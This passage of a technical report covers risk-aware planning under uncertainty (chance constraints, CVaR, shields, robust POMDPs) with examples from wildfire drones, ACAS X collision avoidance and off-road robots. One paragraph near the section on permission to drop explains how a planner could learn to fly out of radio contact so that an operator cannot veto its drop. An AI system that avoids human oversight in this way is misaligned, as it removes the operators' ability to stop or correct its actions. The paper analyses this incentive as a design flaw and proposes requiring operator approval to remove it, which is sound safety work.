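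| Collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% | 32% |
| Carbon storage | 5% | 5% | 69% | 100% |

The fixed threshold probably did so badly because the planner gives a score of zero to every action that breaks the limit. If all of them break it, the planner can't use the scores to pick the least dangerous one. In LightDark, the search without the network was as safe as the full method but earned an average reward of 1.86, compared with 13.07 for the full method.

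Most of the performance comes from the trained network. Without search, its suggested actions failed on 1%, 0% and 6% of runs, with slightly lower rewards than the full method. In LightDark, Moss and colleagues also ran BetaZero with failure penalties from 10 to 1,000, and ConstrainedZero balanced safety and reward better than BetaZero did with any of those penalties. This supports their main point that a designer can state a target instead of searching for the right penalty. But 100 runs are too few to confirm a limit of 1%, because a system that fails 3% of the time has a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure.

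### A scratch and a death

Suppose two drone policies each fail on 1% of flights. A failure under the first scratches the drone's casing, at a cost of 10, while a failure under the second kills someone, which the designer has assigned a cost of 10,000. Normal flights cost 5 under the first policy and 4.9 under the second. If $F$ contains both kinds of failure, both policies meet a limit of 1%. A planner that leaves the cost of failures out of its objective, as ConstrainedZero does, chooses the second policy because its normal flights cost 0.1 less. At α = 0.05, the CVaR is 6 for the first policy and about 2,004 for the second, so a planner that minimizes CVaR chooses the first.

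The designer can fix the constraint by giving each kind of failure its own limit, such as 1% for scratches and one in a million for deaths. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) allows any number of such limits, but assumes the agent can see the state. Separate limits work well when the harms fall into a few clear classes, and less well when they range continuously from a scratch to a wreck.

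CVaR has the opposite weakness. Suppose the long route always costs 10, and the short one costs 5 but has a small chance of killing someone. At α = 0.05, a CVaR planner takes the short route if that chance is below about one in 40,000. At that risk, 40,000 flights on the short route save about 200,000 units and kill one person on average. A limit of one in a million would forbid these flights, however much they saved. Below the limit, however, the constraint gives no reason to reduce the risk further. A planner with this limit will accept a risk of one in two million to save one unit of fuel.

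In their paper on faster evaluation, Pariente and Indelman call the two approaches "complementary rather than interchangeable". Chance constraints keep an agent out of forbidden states, while CVaR reduces the worst total costs. A trader who wants to limit losses would find it unnatural to declare certain asset prices forbidden. Pariente and Indelman also prefer a cumulative objective for a robot that must weigh fuel, obstacles and other demands together. That is less convincing if one of the obstacles is a person, because adding up the costs lets fuel savings offset greater danger.

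A designer can combine the two. In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) minimise one risk measure while limiting others, such as one for fuel, but they assume a visible state. When the state is hidden, Zhitnikov and Indelman's framework can limit the CVaR of how far the agent may be outside the safe region. Unlike a limit on probability alone, this takes into account how far outside the agent might be. If there is a 1% chance of being 10 centimetres outside, the CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2 centimetres, but if there is a 1% chance of being 10 metres outside, it is 2 metres.

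Pariente and Indelman similarly apply CVaR to the immediate cost within each belief and then minimise the expected sum, so existing planners need only a new cost calculation. In their error bounds, the factor 1/α appears once instead of compounding with every step.

### Guarantees instead of averages

A *shield* is a filter between the planner and the controls. It blocks every action that could break a rule and lets the planner choose among the rest. When the state is hidden, the shield has to account for every state that has a positive probability under the belief. If a drone's belief gives a 99.9% probability to being in open air but some probability to being just west of a power line, the shield blocks "fly east".

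An action may be harmless now but leave the agent too little charge to get home, so the shield has to look more than one step ahead. The designer works out in advance the sets of possible states from which the agent can obey the rule indefinitely. The shield allows an action only if every possible observation leads to another such set. Even 20 states give more than a million sets to consider.

A shield uses only the list of what is possible, not the probabilities, so it still works if a risk estimated at 1% is really 10%. But it fails if the model wrongly excludes an event. An ordinary particle filter cannot supply the set of possible states, because it may have dropped some of them. A shield can also block too much. If sensor errors follow a bell curve, every position remains possible, and even hovering might count as unsafe. The designer then has to ignore errors beyond some size, which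 brings back a small probability of failure.

Chatterjee and colleagues guarantee the total result instead of the states along the way. In terms of costs, their planner minimises the expected cost subject to

$$P(R > \tau) \le \alpha$$

Limiting the probability that the total cost exceeds τ is the same as requiring that the VaR of the total cost be at most τ. Such a limit can rule out the option with the higher average. If one gamble pays 10,000 with a probability of 1% and another pays 100 with a probability of 99%, the first has the higher average, 100 against 99, but a planner that must earn at least 100 with a probability of 99% can only choose the second.

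RAO\* could solve this problem if the state included the running total, but it would still understate the risk when stopped early. Chatterjee and colleagues' own algorithm instead starts with a risk estimate of 100% and lowers it only as simulations find ways to meet the threshold. A linear program then chooses the probability of each action. The method needs observable rewards and, like VaR, does not account for the size of losses beyond the threshold. An earlier paper, *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, covers the strict case in which every run must meet the threshold.

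### What if the model is wrong?

A chance constraint limits the probability of failure in the model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) states that its planner must never enter a failure set, but that this rule is enforced in a model learned from recorded data, not in the real environment. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) seeks a guarantee for the real robot when the planner has only an approximate model. That guarantee is an average over many planning problems, so a 5% limit would allow a robot to fail every time on one problem in twenty.

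The protection that CVaR offers against a wrong model follows from its *dual form*:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\xi} E[\xi Z] \quad \text{with } 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ and } E[\xi] = 1$$

CVaR is the highest expected cost an adversary can cause by multiplying the probabilities of whole outcomes by up to 1/α, the same limit as in the rule for splitting CVaR across steps. The short route's CVaR of 45 at α = 0.05 therefore means that its expected cost is at most 45 for any crash probability up to 40%. If the crash probability is 10%, for example, the expected cost is only 15.

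Chow and colleagues show that, over a whole mission, the factors at each step multiply, and their product may not exceed 1/α on any path. At α = 0.05, that limit is 20. If the fire detector's false-alarm rate is 20% instead of the 5% in the model, two false alarms in a row are 16 times as likely as in the model, so the CVaR of the true-state costs still covers the error. Three in a row are 64 times as likely, which is over the limit, so the guarantee no longer holds.

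The same α cannot fully cover both chance and model error. If the drone actually crashes on 4% of flights, the short route's CVaR at α = 0.05 is 85, not 45. A planner whose model puts the crash rate at 2% would have to use α = 0.025 to get 85. In general, if the true probabilities may be up to $k$ times as high as in the model, the designer should divide α by $k$. No α helps with a hazard that has zero probability in the model, because CVaR multiplies the model's probabilities by at most 1/α, which leaves zero unchanged.

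A *robust POMDP* deals with model error directly. The designer specifies a set of plausible models, for instance by giving a range for each probability, and the planner minimises the expected cost under the worst of them. The planner can account for a hazard nobody has seen, provided the designer gives its probability a range such as 0 to 0.1%. Pariente and Indelman cite work on robust POMDPs by Osogami (2015) and by Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021).

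A robust planner can be too cautious. Suppose the detector's false-alarm rate may be either 5% or 20%, and two alarms have sounded. The probability of a fire is then 77% if the rate is 5%, or 17% if it is 20%. Sending a crew now means a loss of 10 at either rate. Looking once more, and sending the crew only after another alarm, has an expected loss of 15.7 if the rate is 5% and 5.9 if it is 20%. The robust planner sends the crew now because its worst-case loss is then 10 instead of 15.7. If the true rate is 20%, the expected loss is about 4 units higher than if it had looked again.

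The planner becomes even more cautious if the adversary can choose a new model at every step. Chow and colleagues cite a result by Osogami that iterated risk measures correspond to this kind of adversary. This is why iterated CVaR becomes so pessimistic on long missions. Requiring one budget for the whole mission is less pessimistic, but robust planning without step-by-step independence is NP-hard in general.

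The methods therefore suit different kinds of uncertainty:

| Source of uncertainty | Suitable method | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, with harm of varying severity | CVaR of the true-state costs | Enough savings can outweigh a rare disaster |
| Chance, with a clear kind of failure | Chance constraint | Ignores severity, and any risk below the limit |
| Hidden state, with a known list of possibilities | Further observation, with a shield if the rule is absolute | May block every useful action |
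| Hidden state, with a small chance of great harm | CVaR of the cost within each belief | The danger must be present in the particles |
| Probabilities that are somewhat wrong | CVaR with a smaller α, or a robust POMDP | Errors larger than the designer allowed for |
| A known hazard of unknown probability | Robust POMDP with a range above zero | Extra cost when the hazard is absent |
| A hazard missing from the model | None of these | The designer has to discover it first |

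## What do firefighting drones need that they do not yet have?

A wildfire combines most of these kinds of uncertainty. Embers travel by chance, smoke hides the flames, and nobody has an exact model of how a fire will spread. In June 2026, near Nenana in Alaska, drone systems faced real fires in the finals of XPRIZE Wildfire, a contest run by a non-profit that offers cash prizes for solving hard technical problems. According to Mouallem's *How to win an XPRIZE*, each system had to watch 1,000 square kilometres for eight hours. When organisers lit a test fire, the system had ten minutes to find it and put it out. The system also had to leave alone decoy barbecues and campfires, which had volunteers standing nearby. XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026) adds that each team faced up to three fires and that its system had to work without human intervention.

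In January, XPRIZE chose five finalists from the 29 teams that qualified. Two of them, FireSwarm Solutions and Data Blanket, withdrew before the finals. AURA Foresight, which combined two former semifinalists from Britain and Australia, joined a few weeks before the tests. Wildfire Quest, a partnership between high school students and drone companies, travelled to Alaska but withdrew hours before its trial. That left AURA, the German company Dryad Networks and the American defence company Anduril.

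Anduril failed to detect its first two fires. With less than two hours left, the judges let it withdraw, demonstrate only its suppression drones or try once more, and it chose to try again. EcoPortal's *Durante una prueba, sistemas con drones autónomos vigilaron casi 400 millas cuadradas* (2026) reports that all three teams passed the detection part of the test, so Anduril presumably found its third fire. Two teams also attacked a fire, but neither put one out in time. Dryad Networks (2026) announced in July that it had demonstrated both detection and suppression, so it was probably one of the two.

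In September, XPRIZE (2026) announced $4.55 million in awards for the whole competition, including a track for detecting fires from space. Anduril received $1.2 million for first place and $1 million for detection, Dryad received $800,000 and AURA received $500,000. Nobody won the grand prize, which XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* had listed at $3.5 million.

The finals showed that these systems can find a small fire in a large forest, but were too short to measure how reliably the systems do so. Three teams with three fires each would make only nine trials, and a system that misses 28% of fires still has a 5% chance of finding nine in a row.

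### How the finalists' systems decide

All three systems look for signs of fire, send a drone to check and then attack. AURA puts cameras on boom lifts to watch for smoke. Its software follows the line of sight from a camera until it meets a digital model of the terrain, then compares the result with lines from other cameras. The comparison matters because a single low camera gives a poor estimate of distance. If a camera is 30 metres above flat ground and a fire is 5 kilometres away, an error of a tenth of a degree in the vertical angle can put the fire at 7 kilometres. A second camera off to one side, with the same error in its horizontal angle, can reduce the uncertainty to roughly ten metres. AURA then sends a small drone with a thermal camera and a laser rangefinder to tell real fires from decoys. After confirming a fire, the software coordinates a group of larger drones to attack it.

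Dryad placed 170 solar-powered sensors on the ground to detect the gases from a fire that is still smouldering. If the sensors were spread evenly over 1,000 square kilometres, the average fire would start about 900 metres from the nearest one. In a breeze of 2 metres per second, the gas would take almost eight minutes to reach that sensor, even if the wind blew directly towards it. Dryad can shorten the average delay by putting more sensors where fires are likely to start, which amounts to using a prior belief about the state. After an alarm, one drone locates the fire with an infrared camera and another brings up to 100 litres of liquid.

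Anduril combines an infrared sensor tower with search aircraft. A program called Lattice Fire merges their detections and, after confirming a fire, sends the closest suppression drone. The drone checks the fire's position with its own infrared sensor on the way and drops balls of fire retardant when it arrives.

Mouallem writes that Anduril struggled to get consistent detections from its machines during the trial. Designers of any system with several sensors have to decide how many must detect a fire before the system acts. Suppose two independent sensors each detect 90% of fires and give a false alarm for 5% of decoys. If the system acts only when both give an alarm, it finds 81% of fires and attacks 0.25% of decoys. If one alarm is enough, it finds 99% of fires but attacks almost 10% of decoys. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does and on whether the sensors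 are independent. A campfire produces both heat and smoke, so it may well trigger both sensors.

XPRIZE's descriptions set out a fixed sequence of detection, verification and attack. They don't give the alarm thresholds or the losses behind them, and they don't mention POMDPs or risk measures. A POMDP planner could change the sequence when time is short. The edge of a circular area of 1,000 square kilometres is 18 kilometres from the centre, so a drone flying from the centre at 100 kilometres per hour needs almost eleven minutes to reach it. With ten well-spaced bases, the longest flight takes a little over four minutes, which leaves less than six minutes to notice the fire, check it and put it out.

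A suppression drone can take off while the alarm is still being checked, because it can turn back, although it can't undo dropping its load. If an unnecessary launch counts as a loss of 1 and reaching a fire too late as a loss of 100, launching early is worthwhile whenever the estimated probability of a fire exceeds 1%. In the earlier fire-detector example, a single alarm raised that probability to 15%, so a planner would launch after the first alarm and use the flight time to gather more evidence. The threshold would be higher if the drone might be needed elsewhere, because chasing a false alarm would leave another part of the forest uncovered.

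### Leaving a fire or soaking a campfire

The system has only partial information at each stage of such a mission. It doesn't know whether a heat source is a wildfire, exactly where it is, whether people are next to it or which aircraft are nearby. Some errors do far more harm than others. An unnecessary scouting flight uses some battery charge, while a missed fire may burn a forest or a town. Dropping a hundred litres of water, which weighs 100 kilograms, on a campfire could injure someone sitting beside it.

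Suppose the drone has reached a heat source that is either a wildfire or a campfire with people beside it, and there is no time for another look. Dropping the load on the campfire costs 1,000, and a correct decision costs nothing. The drone should then drop its load if its belief in a wildfire is above the following levels:

| Cost of leaving a real wildfire | Threshold for the lowest expected cost | Threshold for the lowest CVaR at α = 0.05 |
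|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 50% | Tie between 5% and 95% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 0.5% |

Risk aversion makes the drone more reluctant to drop its load when missing a wildfire counts as a loss of only 100, perhaps because the fire is remote and a crew is on its way. If the fire threatens a town and a miss counts as a loss of 10,000, risk aversion makes the drone more willing to drop, and the planner would do so even on a heat source that is 99% likely to be a campfire with people beside it. CVaR gives extra weight to whichever error has the larger loss, so a risk-averse drone isn't necessarily careful with bystanders. When both errors have a loss of 1,000, CVaR cannot distinguish a 10% belief that the heat source is a wildfire from a 90% belief, since either action may lead to that loss, which fills the entire tail.

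A chance constraint explicitly protects bystanders by limiting the probability of hitting them. If the limit is 1%, the drone must be at least 99% sure that it won't hit anyone before it drops anything, however much damage a missed fire would do. It would therefore leave a fire at the edge of a town alone if it were only 98% sure. Neither method determines whether that is acceptable, so someone has to decide. The best remedy is usually a better observation, such as a second thermal image from another angle. Getting one takes time, which is a strong reason to launch early.

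A collision with another aircraft could do more harm than either of these errors. DroneXL (2026) reports that an unauthorised hobby drone struck a Super Scooper, a crewed plane that drops water, over the Palisades Fire near Los Angeles. The drone was part of the hidden state for the plane's crew. A planner that assigns no probability to unannounced aircraft will not slow down or search for them, however small its α is.

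### One map instead of 2^10,000

Wildfire planning research starts from a fire map. A grid of 100 × 100 cells, each either burning or not, has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible maps, a number with more than 3,000 digits. An exact belief would need a probability for each map. For a problem of this size, a surveillance and suppression planner from 2024 replaced the belief with a single map that all its drones share.

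How much information this discards depends on what the map records. If the map only marks each cell as burning or clear, it doesn't distinguish a cell that a drone inspected a minute ago from one that nobody has seen for an hour. It also has to record the 15% belief after a single alarm as either burning or clear. The planner then can't calculate the value of another reading, because the map shows no uncertainty.

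A map with a probability in each cell keeps this information and needs only 10,000 numbers, but it does not record how the cells depend on each other. Suppose a road crosses 20 cells and each has a 10% chance of burning within the hour. If the cells burn independently, two will burn on average, and the average over the worst 10% of cases is 4.6. If all of them burn when the fire jumps one ridge and none burn otherwise, the average is still two, but in the worst 10% of cases all 20 burn. The map is the same either way. It is enough for a planner that minimises the expected number of burning cells, but one that minimises CVaR (the average over the worst cases) may underestimate the risk and send an evacuation convoy down a road that has a 10% chance of burning along its whole length.

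If drones share the map and the program treats every report as independent, it would count two drones' photographs of the same sun-heated rock as two pieces of evidence of a fire.

Particles avoid some of this loss because each one is a complete fire map that keeps the connections between cells. Two hundred maps of 10,000 cells take up little memory, but they can miss rare events. If the fire has a 1% chance of jumping the ridge, there is a 13% chance that none of the 200 maps shows the jump. A risk-averse planner would have to simulate such events more often than they occur, as Greenberg and colleagues do in training.

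Other research avoids an explicit belief by training a neural network. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Distributed Wildfire Surveillance with Autonomous Aircraft Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for teams of small fixed-wing aircraft in simulation. In one version, each aircraft reacts only to what it currently sees. In the other, the aircraft build a shared map of the fire and record when they last visited each place, which restores some information about how old each observation is. Haksar and Schwager (2018), in *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fighting Forest Fires with a Network of Aerial Robots*, trained drones to put fires out. They first showed that exact solutions are computationally infeasible for a fire of realistic size, then gave each drone a policy that needs only local information. In simulation, this policy did better than a hand-tuned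 rule.

Both projects train for the highest expected reward rather than to limit the worst outcomes. This is often reasonable for surveillance, where a patrol makes thousands of small choices about where to look next and one wasted pass does little harm. The argument for a risk-averse objective is stronger when a drone drops something, or when a single unseen fire can cut off the only road out of a valley.

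### Where the largest losses occur

US federal agencies already use drones to map wildfires, find hotspots and ignite controlled burns, according to *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response* (Hossain, 2026). Using drones to put out fires is much newer. The California company Seneca makes drones that drop fire-suppressing foam, and Aspen, Colorado, bought five, which DroneXL (2026) expected to begin work in the summer of 2026. In November, *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (Zander, 2026) reported that local crews were training to fly them and that their effectiveness was still unknown.

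Strong wind can ground firefighting drones however good their planner is. According to DroneXL's article on the Aspen purchase, some fires began in winds so severe that no conventional firefighting aircraft could fly for the first 12 hours, and Seneca's drones could not have flown either. This matters when judging a drone programme by its effect on the worst outcomes. Suppose that 95 of 100 fires start in moderate weather and cost 10 each, while 5 start in extreme wind and cost 1,000 each. If drones put out half of the first group and none of the second, the average cost falls from 59.5 to about 54.8, but the CVaR at α = 0.05 stays at 1,000.

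Drones could still reduce the tail by putting out a small fire before the wind rises. Dryad's approach depends on arriving early because, as XPRIZE explains, a drone can extinguish a fire in its first minutes but not an established one. A planner could use the weather forecast to decide how quickly to respond. An unchecked alarm deserves a faster response on the afternoon before a windstorm than before a day of rain, because a fire left burning would do much more damage. In the campfire example, the forecast of a windstorm would move the drone from the first row of the table towards the last.

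Darkness and smoke also restrict flying. Crewed aircraft normally fight fires only when pilots can see well enough to avoid hitting the ground or each other. NASA is developing systems to manage the airspace so that drones and remotely piloted aircraft can also work at night. If these succeed, drones would be most useful when crewed aircraft cannot fly, and the two would be less likely to collide.

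### Permission to fly and permission to drop

In the United States, a drone pilot normally has to keep the aircraft in sight, and anyone who wants to fly farther needs special permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A system that guards 1,000 square kilometres has to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, called Part 108, that would make such flights routine at up to 400 feet. Responsibility would rest mainly with the organisation that operates the drones instead of with an individual pilot. Drones would have to give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position, but would generally have priority over those that do not.

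Those provisions fit parcel delivery better than firefighting. A height limit usually keeps drones below other traffic, but planes that drop water or retardant also descend below 400 feet, often into smoke. Under a rule based on broadcasts, an aircraft with a broken or missing transmitter remains in the part of the state the drone cannot observe. A drone near a fire therefore needs its own way to detect other aircraft, or someone to keep it away from them. In Nenana, the University of Alaska Fairbanks's drone test centre managed the airspace for all the teams, and XPRIZE chose the site partly because few people live there. This made the trials safer, but they did not test whether the systems could keep clear of other aircraft or work near houses.

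The load also needs approval. Wildfire Quest had designed a capsule to carry its suppressant, but the FAA did not approve it, so the team switched to vacuum-sealed bags that fell through a trapdoor. A bag may drift, burst or stick differently from a capsule, so the planner's estimate of where the load will land has to be redone with new tests.

Another question is who may stop a drop. The XPRIZE rules excluded human intervention, but the products fire departments are testing keep people involved. In Seneca's system, according to TechSpot, firefighters direct autonomous drones. A firefighter may know something the drone's sensors cannot show, such as that a crew has just moved into the area. But a firefighter's review is much less useful if they see only the thermal image that misled the software.

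Only some of these requirements are matters of degree that a risk measure could express:

| Requirement | Suitable form in a planner | Can a risk measure express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to fly beyond the operator's sight | Allowed areas and heights | No, the flight is either permitted or not |
| Approval of the load | Removal of unapproved actions | No, though CVaR can summarise how far test drops land from the target |
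| Separation from crewed aircraft | Chance constraint on coming too close | Partly, through the CVaR of how far a drone enters the protected distance |
| No drop on people | Chance constraint, with a shield around known crews | Partly, but fire damage must not be able to outweigh it |
| Human authority over a drop | No release without consent | No |
| Limiting damage from missed fires | CVaR of the true-state costs | Yes |

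The row on human authority needs particular care, because a planner may treat a person's veto as another loss to avoid. Suppose an operator stops one drop in ten, and the planner's model assumes that each stop leaves a real fire burning, for a loss of 100. A flight path that loses radio contact just before the drop then reduces the modeled loss by 10 on average, since nobody can intervene. Lowering α makes this worse. At α = 0.05, the loss from a possible veto has a CVaR of 100, so the planner would accept a detour that adds a loss of up to 100 to avoid it.

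The drone has this incentive to lose contact because the rule lets it proceed unless someone objects. Requiring an operator's approval before the drone releases its load removes the incentive. However, the operator then has to answer within a ten-minute response, and a drone behind a ridge with no radio link has to let a real fire burn.

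## What have aircraft and ground robots shown?

Firefighting drones have little operational record, but airliners have carried automatic collision-avoidance equipment for decades. The newest generation, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), maintains a probability distribution over the other aircraft's position and minimises expected cost. Several ground robots have driven through caves, rubble and snow using planners that minimise CVaR.

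### A cost for every encounter

The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), projects the courses of two aircraft in straight lines. If they would pass too close, it models a standard climb and a standard descent, assumes that the pilot responds after 5 seconds, and recommends whichever gives more separation. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS directed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew descended instead, because an air traffic controller had told them to, and the aircraft collided. TCAS's rules did not allow it to reverse its advice to the second crew, which had obeyed.

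In 2010, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed having a computer derive collision avoidance rules for unmanned aircraft from models of the aircraft, the sensors and the intruder. ACAS X applies this idea to airliners as well. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a decision process with up to 10 million states, each a combination of positions and velocities. The actions are the instructions the system can give the pilots, including no instruction. A near mid-air collision carries a very large penalty and an alert a small one, with further penalties for reversing an instruction or demanding a steeper climb or descent.

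The computer works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. The penalty for an action in a given state is the penalty for any alert plus the average penalty of the states that may follow. The calculation takes about 10 minutes on one processor. It fills a table of about 300 megabytes, so the system doesn't have to search in flight.

The table gives a cost $Q(s,a)$ for each action as if the state were known. Once a second, the aircraft updates its belief from new measurements and averages the table's entries:

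$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an alert a penalty of 1. If the intruder is going to pass just above, the chance of a near-collision is 5% if the aircraft climbs, 0.1% if it descends and 1% if it does nothing. If the intruder is going to pass just below, the figures for climbing and descending are reversed.

| Action | Intruder above | Intruder below | Belief: 50% above | Belief: 90% above |
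|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 501 | 11 | 256 | 452 |
| Descend | 11 | 501 | 256 | 60 |
| No alert yet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the system estimates a 50% probability that the intruder is above, it waits. It tells the pilot to descend once that probability exceeds 82%. The real table contains a similar delay for aircraft at nearly the same height, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. Waiting can help because an early alert may be unnecessary or may commit the crew to the wrong direction.

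Averaging the table is a shortcut that treats the state as if it would become known one second later. It therefore ignores whether one action would produce better information than another. That would be a serious defect in a drone that must decide whether to look at a fire again, but it matters less here because measurements arrive every second whatever the pilots do.

### Half the risk and fewer alerts

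Kochenderfer and colleagues compared TCAS and ACAS X on simulated encounters and on radar records of more than 100,000 real ones. The *risk ratio*, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it, was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. TCAS therefore prevented about 91% of near-collisions and ACAS X about 95%. ACAS X cut the remaining risk by almost half (47% in the article). The article also mentions a 54% improvement, but that seems to be the share of TCAS's risk that remained with ACAS X.

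ACAS X also gave 40% fewer alerts than TCAS. The reduction was 56% for aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet apart in altitude, and 78% for those 1,000 feet apart. But on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, ACAS X gave 2,783 more alerts, an increase of more than a third. The designers had not included such approaches in the model.

These results date from before the first flight tests. Both systems faced the same simulated encounters, so the results measure the decision logic, not the equipment. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, still uses tables computed in advance, which now take up 5 gigabytes.

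### Does this settle the argument for expected cost?

ACAS X chooses the action with the lowest expected cost and uses no separate risk measure, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the claim that a safety-critical agent needs a risk-averse objective. Expected cost suits the setting because airlines make millions of flights, so a regulator reasonably wants the fewest collisions per million flights, which is an average. Nearly all mid-air collisions are also catastrophic, so a tail measure would find few differences in severity. As with the drone's two routes, minimising CVaR would be almost the same as multiplying the collision cost by 1/α, which the designers could do by changing one number.

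Using CVaR here would probably be a mistake. With the penalties above, the system alerts the crew when doing so lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than 1 in 10,000. With CVaR at α = 0.05, the threshold would fall to 1 in 200,000, and many more crews would be told to avoid aircraft that would not have hit them. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts already come during normal procedures with no risk of collision. Needless manoeuvres can also bring an aircraft into conflict with a third one, and pilots who receive many confusing alerts may stop trusting them.

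Critics of expected cost can reply that nobody independently worked out how bad a collision is compared with an alert. Over six rounds, the designers ran simulations, compared the results with their targets and changed the logic. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance* that they first tuned the system for safety and few alerts, and later for other operational goals. The Flight Safety Foundation compares the process to tuning a radio with three knobs, one of which is the cost table. Majumdar and Pavone's warning about adjusting costs until a robot behaves well seems to describe this process.

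Tests that did not depend on the costs served as a check on the tuning. A badly chosen collision cost would have led to too many near-collisions or too many alerts in those tests. The safety requirement was therefore expressed more in the tests than in the objective, and a team that tuned α instead of the costs would have needed the same tests.

The model mattered at least as much. TCAS assumes that pilots respond in one particular way, whereas the ACAS X model assigns probabilities to a wide range of response delays. The weakness on parallel approaches also came from a gap in the model. Neither the improvement nor the weakness depended on whether the planner was risk-averse.

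### Terrain scored by its worst cases

Unlike an airline fleet, a robot exploring a cave may have only one chance. The same is true of Mars rovers, which have to cross slopes that maps show only roughly, as Ahmadi and colleagues point out. In 2021, robots from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used CVaR in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research agency's contest for robots in tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) calls their system the first to put a CVaR planner and controller on a fully autonomous robot.

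The system, STEP, comes from Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*. It merges laser scans into a grid map and estimates several dangers for each cell, including collision, a high step, tipping over, poor footing and slipping. Each estimate has a mean and a spread, and the spread is larger where the sensors have a poor view. STEP adds the dangers together with weights and treats the total as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which gives

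$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability α, and $\varphi$ is the height of the curve there. The fraction is 0.11 at α = 0.95 and 2.06 at α = 0.05. (Fan and colleagues number α the other way round.) Suppose a nearby cell has a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.05, and a distant one has a mean of 0.1 and a spread of 0.2. At α = 0.95 the distant cell scores 0.12 and looks better than the nearby one, at 0.21. At α = 0.05 it scores 0.51 against 0.30. As the robot approaches and gets a better view, the spread shrinks and the route may open up again.

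One planner searches the map for a long-range route with a low total score. A second planner chooses a path for the next few metres, accounting for the robot's speed and tilt, and treats cells above a maximum CVaR as obstacles. If it finds no acceptable path, the robot brakes.

Adding up the scores along a route amounts to using iterated CVaR and is just as pessimistic. Over 100 cells with independent errors and the same spread σ, STEP adds a margin of 206σ to the mean at α = 0.05, while the static CVaR of the total would add only 20.6σ. The larger margin would be right if all the cells were wrong together because a single error in the robot's estimated position had shifted the whole map.

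The bell curve can also understate the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a cell has a 2% chance of containing a drop that destroys the robot, and the loss is 1 if the robot is destroyed and 0 otherwise. The true CVaR at α = 0.01 is 1. A bell curve with the same mean and spread gives 0.39, which STEP's maps would colour as a moderate risk.

### What the field tests measured

Fan and colleagues ran 50 simulations on random maps with a goal 8 metres away. The nearly risk-neutral planner took shorter paths than the cautious one, which made long detours through safer cells. A four-legged robot then covered 420 metres in 24 minutes in a California lava tube and reached every goal it received. A wheeled robot explored two levels of an abandoned subway. In the final of the DARPA contest, the robots crossed stairs, narrow passages and loose rock, though the team finished fifth of eight. The contest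 scored teams on the objects they found, so the ranking is little evidence for or against the planner.

None of these field tests ran the same robot with an expected-cost planner. They show that CVaR is quick enough to compute on a moving robot, but not that it prevented any accidents.

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), a later system, allows a more direct comparison. It drove a full-size off-road vehicle around a snowy 1.4-kilometre course. A neural network predicted a distribution of costs for each patch of ground, and one version of the planner used the mean while another used CVaR. The intervention counts in the table include collisions.

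| Planner | Collisions | Interventions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, mean cost | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Network, CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Simpler network, no filling in of unseen ground | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s |

The CVaR version took about 20 seconds longer than the mean-cost version to cover the course. It also steered around a group of traffic cones that the mean-cost version tried to drive through. The network had never seen cones in training, so its prediction was uncertain, and CVaR turned that uncertainty into a higher cost. This is probably the best field evidence for a risk-averse planner on a robot, but it is weak. If both versions were equally likely to hit something, there would still be a one in four chance that two collisions both involved the mean-cost version. The paper's main result, 80% fewer navigation errors,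 reflects the combined effect of CVaR and filling in unseen ground.

Other results are harder to credit to the risk measure. Dong, Papalia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds*, predict tyre damage for each angle of approach to a rock and add the CVaR of that damage to the planner's cost function. Their vehicle crossed a simulated boulder field in 91% of attempts, compared with 73% for the baseline, but much of the gain may come from taking the angle into account. Guo, Zhang and Schwertfeger (2026), in *Robot-Body-Aware Traversal Risk Graph Planning for Wheeled-Legged Robots in Complex Terrain*, combine the mean and the upper tail of terrain risk under the robot's whole body. Their robot won awards for autonomy and mobility at a robotics conference in 2026, but those awards reflect the performance of its entire navigation system,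 and the risk measure is only one part of it.

Where a designer applies caution may also matter. EVORA, a 2024 system from MIT's Aerospace Controls Laboratory, uses pessimistic predictions of wheel grip, so the simulated vehicle slips more than average and the planner has to find a route that still works. The laboratory reports that EVORA navigated better than planners that assumed average traction or minimised a worst-case expected cost.

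### The Tempe crash

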